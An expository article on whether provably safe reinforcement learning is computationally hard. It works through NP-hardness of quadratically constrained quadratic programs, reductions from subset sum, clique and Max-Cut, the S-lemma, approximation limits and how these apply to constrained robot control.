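# Is provably safe reinforcement learning computationally hard? NP-hardness in constrained control and what follows from it

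## The claim and the notions it uses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and observing the costs or rewards that follow. Engineers use it to control robots and other machines, where a bad action can do damage. Safe reinforcement learning adds safety constraints to the task. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to constraints during learning as well as deployment. Some methods only make violations rarer, while others come with a mathematical proof that the controller never violates the constraints. How much computation it takes to find such controllers is a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size.

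Yaremenko, Dobriborsci and colleagues observe in *A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees* (September 2024), a paper about a small wheeled robot, that methods which need no prior knowledge of the system offer no guarantees, and that methods with rigorous guarantees need prior knowledge or a derivation made by hand for the case. Combining these advantages, they write, "likely poses an intractable problem". They give their reason in one sentence of the introduction, which starts from quadratically constrained quadratic programming (QCQP), the task of minimising a quadratic function of several variables subject to quadratic constraints. QCQP is NP-hard, which means roughly that computer scientists expect no fast general algorithm for it. They infer that several problems typical of robotics are NP-hard too, and that algorithms that produce provably safe policies "in an end-to-end fashion"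 are likely either inefficient or suitable only for some problems. End-to-end here means that one learned mapping leads from observations to actions, without a safety argument built by hand for each task.

Two of the premises are in the text of the paper, and the argument needs two more that are not.

1. QCQP is NP-hard.
2. Nonlinear optimal control, feasibility problems and hard-constrained Markov decision processes contain QCQP, and are therefore NP-hard as well.
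3. (Unstated.) An efficient algorithm that produced provably safe policies end-to-end for every system would solve these NP-hard problems efficiently.
4. (Unstated.) P ≠ NP, so no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm.
5. Conclusion: any algorithm that produces provably safe policies end-to-end is probably either inefficient or limited to a subset of problems.

Nonlinear optimal control means choosing a system's inputs over time to minimize an objective function when the equations of motion are not linear. A feasibility problem is the task of determining whether anything satisfies a given set of constraints. Yaremenko and colleagues cite a 1991 paper by Pardalos and Vavasis on quadratic programming for premise 1. They give no proof or reference for the other three premises. Premise 3 is the least mathematical of the four because its truth depends on what a safe-learning algorithm has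 to provide.

### A robot, its policy and its constraints

The robot in the 2024 paper, a TurtleBot3 Burger, is a convenient example. Its state is a triple $(x, y, \vartheta)$, where $x$ and $y$ are its coordinates on the floor and $\vartheta$ is the direction it faces. Its action is a pair of speeds, one for driving forward and one for turning, which the controller chooses every tenth of a second. The robot starts at $(-1, -1)$ and should reach the origin. A disc of radius 0.1 around $(-0.5, -0.5)$ lies on the straight line between the two points. It represents rough ground or another hazard, and inside it the robot can move at no more than a centimetre per second.

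A policy, or controller, is a rule that gives an action for each state, or for each observation if the robot sees only part of the state. The robot's wheels may slip, so the same action in the same state can lead to different places. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a situation with four ingredients: the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, and a cost for each state and action. The expected total cost of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s$ is

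$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(S_t, A_t) \,\middle|\, S_0 = s\right],$$

where $c$ is the cost and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later costs count. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that makes this sum small, usually from experience and without a formula for the transition probabilities. Many authors use rewards in place of costs and maximise.

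Yaremenko and colleagues include the disc in the cost. The cost of each step is $100x^2 + 100y^2 + \vartheta^2$ plus a bell-shaped penalty around the hazard. At the centre of the disc the penalty is about 1,590 per step, compared with a cost of 200 per step at the starting point. Driving through the disc adds a lot to the total cost, but the policy can still do it if the detour would add more, which makes this a soft constraint.

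Another soft form expresses undesirable outcomes as a second cost and limits its expected total. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes this as the usual approach in safe reinforcement learning. If the limit is 0.01 expected entries into the disc per run, a policy that drives into it once in a hundred runs is acceptable.

A hard constraint must hold on every run at every time. For the robot it reads

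$$(x_t + 0.5)^2 + (y_t + 0.5)^2 > 0.1^2 \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0.$$

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, state the general requirement that the state must stay in a safe set and the action within the machine's limits, at every step and from every permitted starting state. They call a policy provably safe if one can prove that it meets this requirement. They add that methods with soft constraints may well produce such policies, but generally without a proof. According to the survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), constraints on individual states are among the most common in real applications and the hardest to handle.

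Hard constraints make sense only if random disturbances are bounded. If a gust of wind can, with some tiny probability, push the robot any distance, no policy can keep it out of the disc with certainty. Yun and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the dynamics are known and deterministic, though one could instead assume a bound on the disturbance. In either case, the proof guarantees safety only if the assumption is true.

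Reaching the goal is yet another requirement. Yaremenko and colleagues' theorem about their own algorithm concerns the probability of reaching the goal, and would hold even if the robot crossed the disc on the way.

### P, NP and reductions

Complexity theory deals with problems that have infinitely many instances. For example, "Is there a safe policy for this room?" is a problem if the room can vary, and each particular room, with all its numbers, is an instance. *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 2000) measures the size of an instance by the number of bits it takes to write it down. The running time $T(s)$ of an algorithm is the longest time it needs on any instance of size $s$. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if $T(s)$ grows no faster than $s^k$ for some fixed $k$, and P is the class of yes-or-no problems with such an algorithm.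 Theorists treat P as a rough equivalent of "efficiently solvable". An optimisation problem becomes a yes-or-no problem if we ask whether its minimum lies below a given number.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a witness, meaning evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on a blog by two complexity theorists, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all groups of 300, yet checking a proposed group takes only 44,850 lookups, one for each pair. The class coNP consists of the problems in which every "no" has such a witness. Suppose the robot moves deterministically and the question is whether a given policy keeps it out of the disc for the next thousand steps from every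 permitted start. A single permitted start from which the robot enters the disc within those steps is a witness for "no".

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A polynomial-time algorithm for B therefore gives one for A, since we can translate an instance of A into an instance of B and solve that. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and coNP-hard if every problem in coNP does. The difference doesn't matter for this argument, because a polynomial-time algorithm for a yes-or-no question also answers the opposite question. A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and also in NP.

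A proof of premise 2 has to reduce a known hard problem to the control problem. That means taking an arbitrary instance of QCQP, or of some other hard problem, and constructing a control task with the same answer, so that the control problem contains the hard one. A reduction in the other direction would not prove hardness, because easy problems can also be reduced to hard ones. Linear programming, in which the objective and all constraints are linear, is the special case of QCQP with every quadratic term equal to zero, and it has polynomial-time algorithms. Likewise, having a quadratic constraint does not by itself make the robot's task hard.

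Blondel and Tsitsiklis prove a small result about control in this way. They start from maximum 2-satisfiability, which is NP-complete. An instance consists of true-or-false variables $u_1, \dots, u_m$, a list of clauses with at most two variables each, such as "$u_1$ or $u_2$", and a number $K$. The problem is to decide whether some assignment satisfies at least $K$ clauses. They replace each variable $u_i$ with a number $a_i$ between 0 and 1, and each clause with an expression that equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. The clause "$u_i$ or $u_j$" becomes $a_i + a_j - a_i a_j$. The sum of these expressions, $A(a)$, gives a family of polynomials $z + K - A(a)$ in $z$, one for each choice of the numbers $a_i$.

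Control engineers call a polynomial stable if all its roots have negative real parts, since a system with that characteristic polynomial settles down by itself. Here the only root is $A(a) - K$, so the whole family is stable exactly when $A(a) < K$ for every choice of $a$. Because $A$ is linear in each $a_i$ separately, it reaches its maximum at a point where every $a_i$ is 0 or 1, which is a true/false assignment. The family is therefore stable exactly when no assignment satisfies $K$ or more clauses, so a fast test for stability would solve an NP-complete problem. Strictly, this shows coNP-hardness, because a "yes" to the stability question is a "no" to the satisfiability question, but Blondel and Tsitsiklis use "NP-hard" for both.

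### How much hardness rules out

A hardness theorem applies to a family of instances as their size grows, such as "all robots with $n$ state variables" or "all rooms with $n$ obstacles", and whether the problem is hard can depend on which quantity grows. The theorem does not apply to the single task of steering one TurtleBot around one disc, which has no complexity class. It also concerns the worst instances of each size, so an algorithm may be fast on nearly all instances and still not run in polynomial time because of a few. Blondel and Tsitsiklis warn against giving up on a problem because it is NP-hard, since engineers routinely solve many such problems, exactly or approximately.

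The difficulty of an NP-hard problem can also depend on how large its numbers are. In the knapsack problem, the task is to choose the most valuable selection from $n$ items, each with a value and a weight, without exceeding a weight limit. The problem is NP-hard, but an algorithm solves it in a number of steps that is about $n^2$ times the largest item value. This running time is called pseudo-polynomial because it is polynomial in the values of the numbers but exponential in the number of digits needed to write them. An NP-hard problem with a pseudo-polynomial algorithm is called weakly NP-hard, and it is often manageable when the numbers are moderate.

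A strongly NP-hard problem stays NP-hard even if all the numbers in the input are small. Its difficulty comes from the number of combinations, and no pseudo-polynomial algorithm solves it unless P = NP.

A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) finds a solution whose value is within any chosen relative error $\varepsilon$ of the best, in time polynomial in the input size and in $1/\varepsilon$. Knapsack has an FPTAS that takes on the order of $n^3/\varepsilon$ operations. The selection it returns respects the weight limit exactly and falls short only in value. This kind of approximation is useful for safety because it can make the route around the disc slightly longer but never lets the route enter the disc.

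Premise 4 remains unproved. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. Even a proof of P = NP would not necessarily provide algorithms fast enough to use. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that proving P ≠ NP is difficult partly because a proof has to exclude every possible polynomial-time algorithm, including ones that do no searching. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue about computing polynomials with additions and multiplications, which is explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The P versus NP problem itself was still open in early December.

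Another gap between NP-hardness and practice is that reinforcement learning algorithms usually make random choices. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) proves that finding near-optimal policies in one class of learning problems is NP-hard, and notes that such a result excludes only deterministic polynomial-time algorithms. To exclude randomised ones too, the paper uses a stronger assumption, the randomised exponential time hypothesis.

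### Four tasks that go by the name of safety

"Producing a safe policy" can mean finding any safe policy or finding the best one. Finding any safe policy is trivial for the TurtleBot, because it can avoid the disc by staying at its starting point, but an aircraft in flight doesn't have that option. Yun and colleagues try to maximise the return among all safe policies. The best safe policy is itself safe, so finding it is at least as hard as finding any safe policy. But finding any safe policy can be easier, so a proof that optimal control is NP-hard does not show whether finding a safe controller is hard. Premise 2 mixes the two problems, because optimal control means finding the best policy and feasibility means finding any safe one.

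Checking a policy that someone else supplies can be much easier or much harder than finding one. It is easy to verify that a policy of standing still is safe, but nobody may be able to prove that a large neural network is, even if it drives equally safely. Blondel and Tsitsiklis caution that the complexity of analysis and that of design are less directly related than one might expect. Their example is a family of polynomials whose coefficients depend linearly on uncertain parameters. A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether every member is stable, but in 2000 nobody knew of one that could decide whether at least one member is.

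Finally, an engineer may want the robot to learn without accidents. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraints*, require safety at every time step of training. Here the transition probabilities are unknown, so part of the difficulty is missing information, which more computation cannot supply. A robot that does not know how far it slides when it brakes has to brake somewhere to find out, and it needs some prior knowledge of where braking is harmless. NP-hardness concerns the computation needed to solve a fully specified instance, so it does not capture the difficulty that comes from missing information.

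## Quadratic optimisation with quadratic constraints

A quadratically constrained quadratic program has $n$ real unknowns, which form a vector $x$, and looks like this:

$$\min_{x \in \mathbb{R}^n} \; x^\top P_0 x + q_0^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad x^\top P_i x + q_i^\top x + r_i \le 0, \quad i = 1, \dots, m.$$

Each $P_i$ is a symmetric matrix, each $q_i$ a vector and each $r_i$ a number. An equation can be written as two inequalities, and a constraint is linear when $P_i = 0$. The feasibility version has no objective.

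### Zeros and ones inside a continuous problem

The only real solutions of $x^2 = x$ are 0 and 1. Imposing this equation on every variable in a program therefore makes each one a yes-or-no choice, even though the variables are real numbers. Any problem of choosing some of $n$ items under linear or quadratic conditions can be written as a QCQP in this way, and many such problems are NP-hard.

One of them is subset sum. Given a list of whole numbers and a target, the task is to decide whether some of the numbers add up to the target exactly. For the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 9 and the target 14, the program is

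$$x_i^2 = x_i \;\; (i = 1, \dots, 4), \qquad 3x_1 + 5x_2 + 8x_3 + 9x_4 = 14.$$

Only one of the sixteen possible selections, 5 + 9, sums to 14, so the only feasible point is $(0, 1, 0, 1)$. A robot that can take or skip forward moves of 3, 5, 8 and 9 metres and has to stop at 14 metres must solve the same instance. The translation works for every list and takes little more time than copying the numbers, so it is a reduction from subset sum, and QCQP is NP-hard.

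Subset sum is only weakly NP-hard, however. An algorithm can go through the numbers one by one and keep a list of the sums it can reach without exceeding the target. After 3 and 5, the list is 0, 3, 5, 8. Including 8 adds 11 and 13 to the list, and then including 9 adds 14, among others. The list never has more than $T + 1$ entries for a target $T$, so the running time grows like $nT$, which is pseudo-polynomial.

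A different starting problem gives strong hardness. In Max-Cut, the task is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Let $x_i = 1$ if vertex $i$ is in the first group and $x_i = -1$ if it is in the second, which the constraint $x_i^2 = 1$ enforces. The expression $(1 - x_i x_j)/2$ equals 1 if the edge between $i$ and $j$ crosses and 0 if it doesn't. For a pentagon, with five vertices in a ring, the program is

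$$\max \; \tfrac12 (1 - x_1x_2) + \tfrac12 (1 - x_2x_3) + \tfrac12 (1 - x_3x_4) + \tfrac12 (1 - x_4x_5) + \tfrac12 (1 - x_5x_1), \qquad x_i^2 = 1.$$

The five edges cannot all cross. If they did, each of the five products would be $-1$, and multiplying them together would give $-1$, but the result is always $x_1^2 x_2^2 x_3^2 x_4^2 x_5^2 = 1$. Four can cross, for example when $x = (1, -1, 1, -1, 1)$. The coefficients stay this small for every graph, so QCQP is strongly NP-hard. The feasibility version is also strongly NP-hard, because "at least $K$ edges cross" is a quadratic constraint.

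### A single negative eigenvalue

To support the hardness of QCQP, Yaremenko and colleagues cite a stronger theorem from *Quadratic programming with one negative eigenvalue is NP-hard* (Pardalos and Vavasis, 1991), which needs no quadratic constraints. With a suitable choice of axes, any quadratic form $x^\top Q x$ becomes a sum $\lambda_1 u_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_n u_n^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $Q$. A negative eigenvalue marks a direction in which the function curves downwards. If no eigenvalue is negative and the constraints are linear, polynomial-time algorithms find the minimum.

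Many negative eigenvalues were already known to make the problem hard. In the subset-sum example, one can replace $x_i^2 = x_i$ with the linear bounds $0 \le x_i \le 1$ and minimise $\sum_i x_i(1 - x_i)$, which curves downwards in all $n$ directions. This sum is zero only if every $x_i$ is 0 or 1, so the minimum is zero exactly when some selection hits the target.

Pardalos and Vavasis get by with one such direction. They start from the clique problem, which asks whether a graph has $k$ vertices that are all joined to one another, and their objective is $z - w^2$. If $w$ is a weighted sum of the $x_i$, then $w^2$ contains every square $x_i^2$ and every product $x_i x_j$, so one negative square can take the place of $n$. The following version of the construction uses powers of 6 as weights. It requires $0 \le x_i \le 1$, $\sum_i x_i = k$, and $x_i + x_j \le 1$ whenever no edge joins $i$ and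 $j$. Extra variables $y_{ij}$ stand in for the products, with $y_{ij} \ge 0$ and $y_{ij} \ge x_i + x_j - 1$. Two linear equations define

$$w = \sum_i 6^i x_i, \qquad z = \sum_i 36^i x_i + 2\sum_{i<j} 6^{i+j} y_{ij}.$$

Subtracting gives

$$z - w^2 = \sum_i 36^i x_i(1 - x_i) + 2\sum_{i<j} 6^{i+j}(y_{ij} - x_i x_j).$$

If the graph has a clique of size $k$, setting $x_i = 1$ on the clique, $x_i = 0$ elsewhere and $y_{ij} = x_i x_j$ makes this zero. It remains to show that nothing else does. Let $t_i$ be the distance from $x_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. The first sum is at least $\frac12 \sum_i 36^i t_i$. The second can be negative, but $y_{ij} - x_i x_j$ is never below $-\min(t_i, t_j)$, and the powers of 6 below $6^j$ add up to less than $6^j/5$. The second sum, including its factor of 2, therefore lowers the objective by at most $\frac25 \sum_j 36^j t_j$. The objective is then at least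 $\frac{1}{10}\sum_j 36^j t_j$, which is positive unless every $x_i$ is 0 or 1. For example, with two vertices and $x_1 = x_2 = \frac12$, $w$ is 21 and $z$ is at least 666, so the objective is at least $666 - 441 = 225$.

The powers of 6 have about as many digits as the graph has vertices, so the reduction takes polynomial time. One can also build $w$ and $z$ in stages, each six times the previous one plus a new term. Every coefficient in the input is then small, so the problem is strongly NP-hard.

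The result also applies to QCQP, because a program with linear constraints is a QCQP in which $P_1, \dots, P_m$ are zero. It applies to feasibility too if the objective becomes the constraint $z - w^2 \le 0$, so one nonconvex quadratic constraint among many linear ones is enough for hardness. Premise 1 of the 2024 argument is correct, and it holds even for a much narrower class of programs than the argument names.

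Programs with one negative eigenvalue are nevertheless often manageable. Minarchenko and Khamisov (2020), in *On minimization of a quadratic function with one negative eigenvalue*, expect them not to be so difficult in practice, and divide the feasible set into slices along the one concave variable, $w$. On a slice of width $h$, replacing $-w^2$ with a straight line makes the problem convex and introduces an error of at most $h^2/4$. The number of slices depends on the range of $w$, which may be modest in an engineering problem but is about $6^n$ in the clique construction.

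With $t$ concave directions, the slices become the cells of a $t$-dimensional grid. Vavasis's *Approximation algorithms for indefinite quadratic programming* gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ for fixed $t$ but exponential in $t$ for fixed $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error as a fraction of the objective's range. This is consistent with the hardness theorem because the range in the clique construction grows like $36^n$, so even a small $\varepsilon$ can allow an error too large to distinguish a zero minimum from a positive one.

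### Convex programs and single constraints

A QCQP is convex if no $P_i$, including $P_0$, has a negative eigenvalue. The feasible set then contains the line segment between any two of its points, and every local minimum is global. Interior-point methods, which approach the minimum through the inside of the feasible set, reach any chosen accuracy in polynomial time if a bound on the size of the solution is known. They typically need 30 to 60 iterations.

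Keeping the TurtleBot outside a disc is a nonconvex constraint, although keeping it inside one is convex. For example, the points $(-0.7, -0.5)$ and $(-0.3, -0.5)$ are both outside the hazard from the 2024 experiment, but their midpoint is the hazard's centre, so the set of safe positions is not convex. The equation $x^2 = x$ likewise combines a convex constraint, $x^2 - x \le 0$, which confines $x$ to the interval from 0 to 1, with a nonconvex one, $x - x^2 \le 0$, which excludes the values strictly between them. Obstacle avoidance therefore involves the same kind of constraint as the hardness proof, but that does not necessarily make it hard.

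The other well-known easy case allows nonconvexity but only one constraint. The trust-region problem is to minimise any quadratic function $f$ over a ball. It gets its name from numerical methods that replace a complicated function with a quadratic model and trust the model only within a certain distance. Its solution rests on the S-lemma, which concerns two quadratic functions $f$ and $g$ such that $g(x) < 0$ for at least one $x$. According to the lemma, $f(x) \ge 0$ holds wherever $g(x) \le 0$ if and only if some number $\lambda \ge 0$ satisfies

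$$f(x) + \lambda g(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } x.$$

One direction is obvious, because where $g(x) \le 0$ the term $\lambda g(x)$ can only lower the sum. The other direction means that a single number always suffices as a certificate. Take $f = x_1^2 - 2x_2^2$ on the disc $x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 1$. With $\lambda = 2$,

$$x_1^2 - 2x_2^2 + 2(x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1) = 3x_1^2 - 2 \ge -2,$$

so $f$ is never below $-2$ on the disc, and it reaches $-2$ at $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. In general, one looks for the largest $\gamma$ for which some $\lambda \ge 0$ makes $f - \gamma + \lambda g$ nonnegative everywhere. A quadratic function is nonnegative everywhere exactly when a certain matrix of its coefficients has no negative eigenvalue. The search over $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ is therefore a semidefinite program, a convex problem that interior-point methods solve efficiently.

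The S-lemma depends on the fact that for any two quadratic forms $f$ and $g$ (quadratic functions without linear or constant terms), the points $(f(x), g(x))$ over all $x$ form a convex set in the plane, even if neither form is convex. With three forms, the set may not be convex. For example, the triple $(x_1^2, x_2^2, x_1x_2)$ takes the values $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$ but never their midpoint $(\frac12, \frac12, 0)$, since both variables would have to be nonzero while their product is zero. A certificate of this simple kind may therefore not exist when there is more than one constraint. A planned path usually has many constraints, because a hazard that the robot must avoid at every step adds one nonconvex constraint per step.

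### Upper bounds

NP-hardness is only a lower bound. With linear constraints, the yes-or-no version of quadratic programming is also in NP, and Fu, Luo and Ye (1998) accordingly describe the nonconvex case as NP-complete. With quadratic constraints, nobody has shown that the problem is in NP. The obvious witness for "yes" is a feasible point, but this may be too long to write down. The constraints

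$$x_1 = 2, \quad x_2 = x_1^2, \quad x_3 = x_2^2, \quad \dots, \quad x_n = x_{n-1}^2$$

force $x_n = 2^{2^{n-1}}$. With $n = 40$, the last unknown has more than 500 billion binary digits.

Real quadratic feasibility belongs to the complexity class called the existential theory of the reals, which contains every yes-or-no problem that reduces to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It is also complete for this class, meaning that it is at least as hard as every other problem in it, because extra variables can turn any such system into a quadratic one. For instance, $x^3 = 2$ becomes $y = x^2$ and $xy = 2$.

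The class contains NP, because the constraint $x^2 = x$ forces a variable to be 0 or 1, and lies within PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from a large release of AI-generated proofs, lists a paper that places existential-universal sentences about the reals in the counting hierarchy, a class within PSPACE built from problems that compare numbers of solutions. Quadratic feasibility is a special case of such sentences, so this result lowers its upper bound from PSPACE to the counting hierarchy.

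Jeroslow proved in 1973 that integer programming with quadratic constraints is undecidable if the integers are unbounded, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance. The proof starts from the theorem that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has an integer solution. The same method of lowering degrees turns any such equation into quadratic constraints. If the integers are bounded, the problem is decidable, because an algorithm can try every possibility.

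NP-hardness does not imply exponential running time either. Many theorists believed the exponential time hypothesis, under which solving 3SAT (satisfiability with three variables per clause) takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI announced that the hypothesis is false in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, of 26 October 2026. This has had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. But the refutation affects theorems that assumed the hypothesis. The paper on partial $q^\pi$-realizability used a randomised form of the hypothesis to rule out randomised learning algorithms, and that part of its argument is now unsupported. Its NP-hardness theorem and the ones above still hold.

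### Approximation and the Unique Games theorem

Exact solutions are intractable to compute in general, so one can look for nearly optimal ones instead. The standard tool is the semidefinite relaxation, which introduces a matrix $X$ for the products $x_i x_j$ so that every quadratic expression becomes linear in $X$ and $x$. Requiring $X = xx^\top$ would make this an exact reformulation, but that constraint is not convex, and it is the only one that isn't. The relaxation replaces it with the convex condition that $X - xx^\top$ have no negative eigenvalue. This allows more points than the original program, so the relaxation's optimal value may be better than any feasible point of the original can achieve.

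For Max-Cut, relaxing amounts to replacing each number $x_i = \pm 1$ with a vector $v_i$ of length 1, and each product $x_i x_j$ with the inner product $v_i \cdot v_j$. In the pentagon the best arrangement puts the five vectors in a plane, with an angle of 144° between neighbours. The relaxed value is

$$5 \cdot \frac{1 - \cos 144^\circ}{2} \approx 4.52,$$

compared with a true maximum of 4.

Goemans and Williamson found in 1995 how to turn the vectors back into a cut. Their algorithm chooses a random plane through the origin (a hyperplane in higher dimensions) and splits the vertices into two groups by which side their vectors lie on. Two vectors at an angle $\theta$ end up on different sides with probability $\theta/\pi$, and their edge contributes $(1 - \cos\theta)/2$ to the relaxed value. The ratio of the first quantity to the second is smallest at about 134°, where it is 0.878. The cut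 therefore has on average at least 0.878 times the relaxed value, which is itself at least the true maximum. In the pentagon, each edge is cut with probability 144/180 = 0.8, so the average cut has 4 edges, the most possible.

For three decades nobody knew whether a polynomial-time algorithm could guarantee a ratio above 0.878. Håstad had shown that achieving a ratio above 16/17, or about 0.941, is NP-hard. For ratios between 0.878 and 0.941, the only answer depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

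In a unique game, each variable takes a value from a fixed finite list, and constraints apply to pairs of variables. Once one variable in a pair has a value, the constraint permits exactly one value for the other. Max-Cut is an example with two values, since an edge crosses the cut only if its endpoints have different values. If all the constraints can hold together, it is easy to find a solution by trying each value for one variable and following the constraints from there. The unique games conjecture concerns games in which a few constraints must fail. It states that for all small positive $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, some list of values makes it NP-hard to distinguish games in which a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of the constraints can hold from games in which at most a fraction $\delta$ can. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the problem as hard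 even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which presents results from an unreleased internal model, including a proof of the conjecture. The proof is a deterministic polynomial-time reduction from 3SAT to unique games, and it comes with a version verified by the proof checker Lean. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes first reactions from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and she found its central construction, a new error-correcting code, bizarre.

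The Max-Cut question no longer depends on that construction because, as Moshkovitz noted, the release also contains proofs of the main applications that don't use the conjecture. One of them, according to the *OpenAI Math Collection*, shows that approximating Max-Cut within any fixed factor better than the Goemans-Williamson constant is NP-hard, even on simple unweighted graphs. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than about 0.878 of the maximum cut on every graph, and the semidefinite relaxation has the best worst-case guarantee of any polynomial-time method for this QCQP.

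The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for all graphs, and many instances are easier. If the objective rewarded neighbours in the pentagon for being in the same group, putting everyone in one group would be optimal, and the relaxation would give exactly that value. The relaxation of a general QCQP also has no gap under certain conditions that can be checked in polynomial time, and for some random families it is exact with high probability.

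For safety, the more serious limitation is that every division of the vertices is a valid solution to Max-Cut, so an approximate solution can have a lower value but can't be infeasible. If the edges stood for safety conditions, the number of violated conditions would matter, and a division with a good approximation ratio can still violate many. Suppose a graph has 1,000 edges and the best division leaves 10 uncrossed. A division that crosses 0.878 times the maximum of 990 edges crosses about 869 and leaves about 131 uncrossed. Another of OpenAI's direct proofs shows that approximating the smallest number of uncrossed edges within any constant factor is NP-hard.

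Even finding a feasible point of a general QCQP is hard, and a solution of the relaxation need not correspond to a feasible point. For example, if a cut of the pentagon must have value at least 4.5, the relaxation has a solution but the original problem does not. The relaxation is reliable only when it is infeasible, because the original problem then has no solution either. This happens when the required value is 5. A planner that uses the relaxation can prove in this way that no safe plan exists, but it has to check separately that any plan it finds is safe.

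## Finding a controller for a nonlinear or partly observed system

Premise 2 of the 2024 argument concerns control problems, so testing it requires an exact statement of one. In finite-horizon constrained optimal control, a system with state $x_t$ receives an action $u_t$ at each of $T$ steps. Given a starting state $x_0$, the task is

$$\min_{u_0, \dots, u_{T-1}} \; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t(x_t, u_t) + c_T(x_T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{t+1} = f_t(x_t, u_t), \quad g_t(x_t, u_t) \le 0, \quad g_T(x_T) \le 0.$$

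The functions $f_t$ describe the dynamics, the $c_t$ are costs, and the $g_t$ express the hard constraints. The feasibility version drops the costs and asks whether any sequence of actions satisfies the constraints. The system is deterministic, so a fixed list of actions can do as well from $x_0$ as any policy that observes the state. Simulating a safe policy from $x_0$ produces a safe list.

### Two reductions with a single step

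Take an arbitrary QCQP with matrices $P_i$, vectors $q_i$ and numbers $r_i$ as before. Let $T = 1$ and let the next state equal the action, $x_1 = u_0$. Impose the $m$ quadratic constraints on $x_1$ and use the quadratic objective as the final cost. The best action then solves the QCQP, and a permitted action exists exactly when the QCQP is feasible. The dynamics are trivial, so all the difficulty comes from the shape of the safe set.

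The difficulty can also come from the dynamics. Give the next state $m + 1$ components,

$$x_{1,0} = u_0^\top P_0 u_0 + q_0^\top u_0, \qquad x_{1,i} = u_0^\top P_i u_0 + q_i^\top u_0 + r_i \quad (i = 1, \dots, m),$$

require $x_{1,i} \le 0$ for $i \ge 1$, and let the cost be $x_{1,0}$. The constraints are now simple bounds and the cost is linear, but the problem is the same QCQP.

Either source of nonconvexity is therefore enough for strong NP-hardness. Premise 2 is correct for nonlinear optimal control, and also for merely finding a safe plan, because the feasibility version of QCQP is strongly NP-hard too. The TurtleBot has both kinds of nonconvexity, since it must stay outside a disc and its position depends on the sine and cosine of its heading. But its action always has two components, whereas the number of action components in these reductions grows with the size of the QCQP.

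### Subset sum as a four-step drive

A long horizon can take the place of a large action. In the subset-sum instance with the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 9 and the target 14, let $s_t$ be the robot's position and let $u_t$ determine whether it makes the next move:

$$s_0 = 0, \qquad s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t u_t, \qquad u_t^2 = u_t, \qquad s_4 = 14,$$

with $(a_0, a_1, a_2, a_3) = (3, 5, 8, 9)$. The only solution, $u = (0, 1, 0, 1)$, now takes the robot through the positions 0, 0, 5, 5 and 14. State and action are both single numbers, and the dynamics are linear.

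One can again move the nonconvexity into the dynamics by replacing $u_t^2 = u_t$ with the bounds $0 \le u_t \le 1$ and adding a second state variable $e_t$, with $e_0 = 0$ and $e_{t+1} = e_t + u_t(1 - u_t)$, which must satisfy $e_4 \le 0$. The plan $u = (1, 1, 0.75, 0)$ also ends at 14, but it gives $e_4 = 0.1875$, which violates the constraint.

The pseudo-polynomial algorithm for subset sum is an example of dynamic programming, the standard way to solve control problems with few state variables. Its list of reachable sums becomes a list of at most 15 positions that the robot could occupy. With $d$ state variables that take 15 values each, the list could have as many as $15^d$ entries. Control theorists call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

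### Linear dynamics with convex constraints

Control becomes easy when the dynamics are linear and the costs and constraints are convex. If $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$, repeated substitution gives

$$x_t = A^t x_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} A^{t-1-k} B u_k.$$

Every future state is thus a linear function of the actions plus a constant. A convex function of the states is therefore also convex in the actions, so the control problem is a convex program in $u_0, \dots, u_{T-1}$. With quadratic costs and linear constraints it is a convex quadratic program, which polynomial-time algorithms solve.

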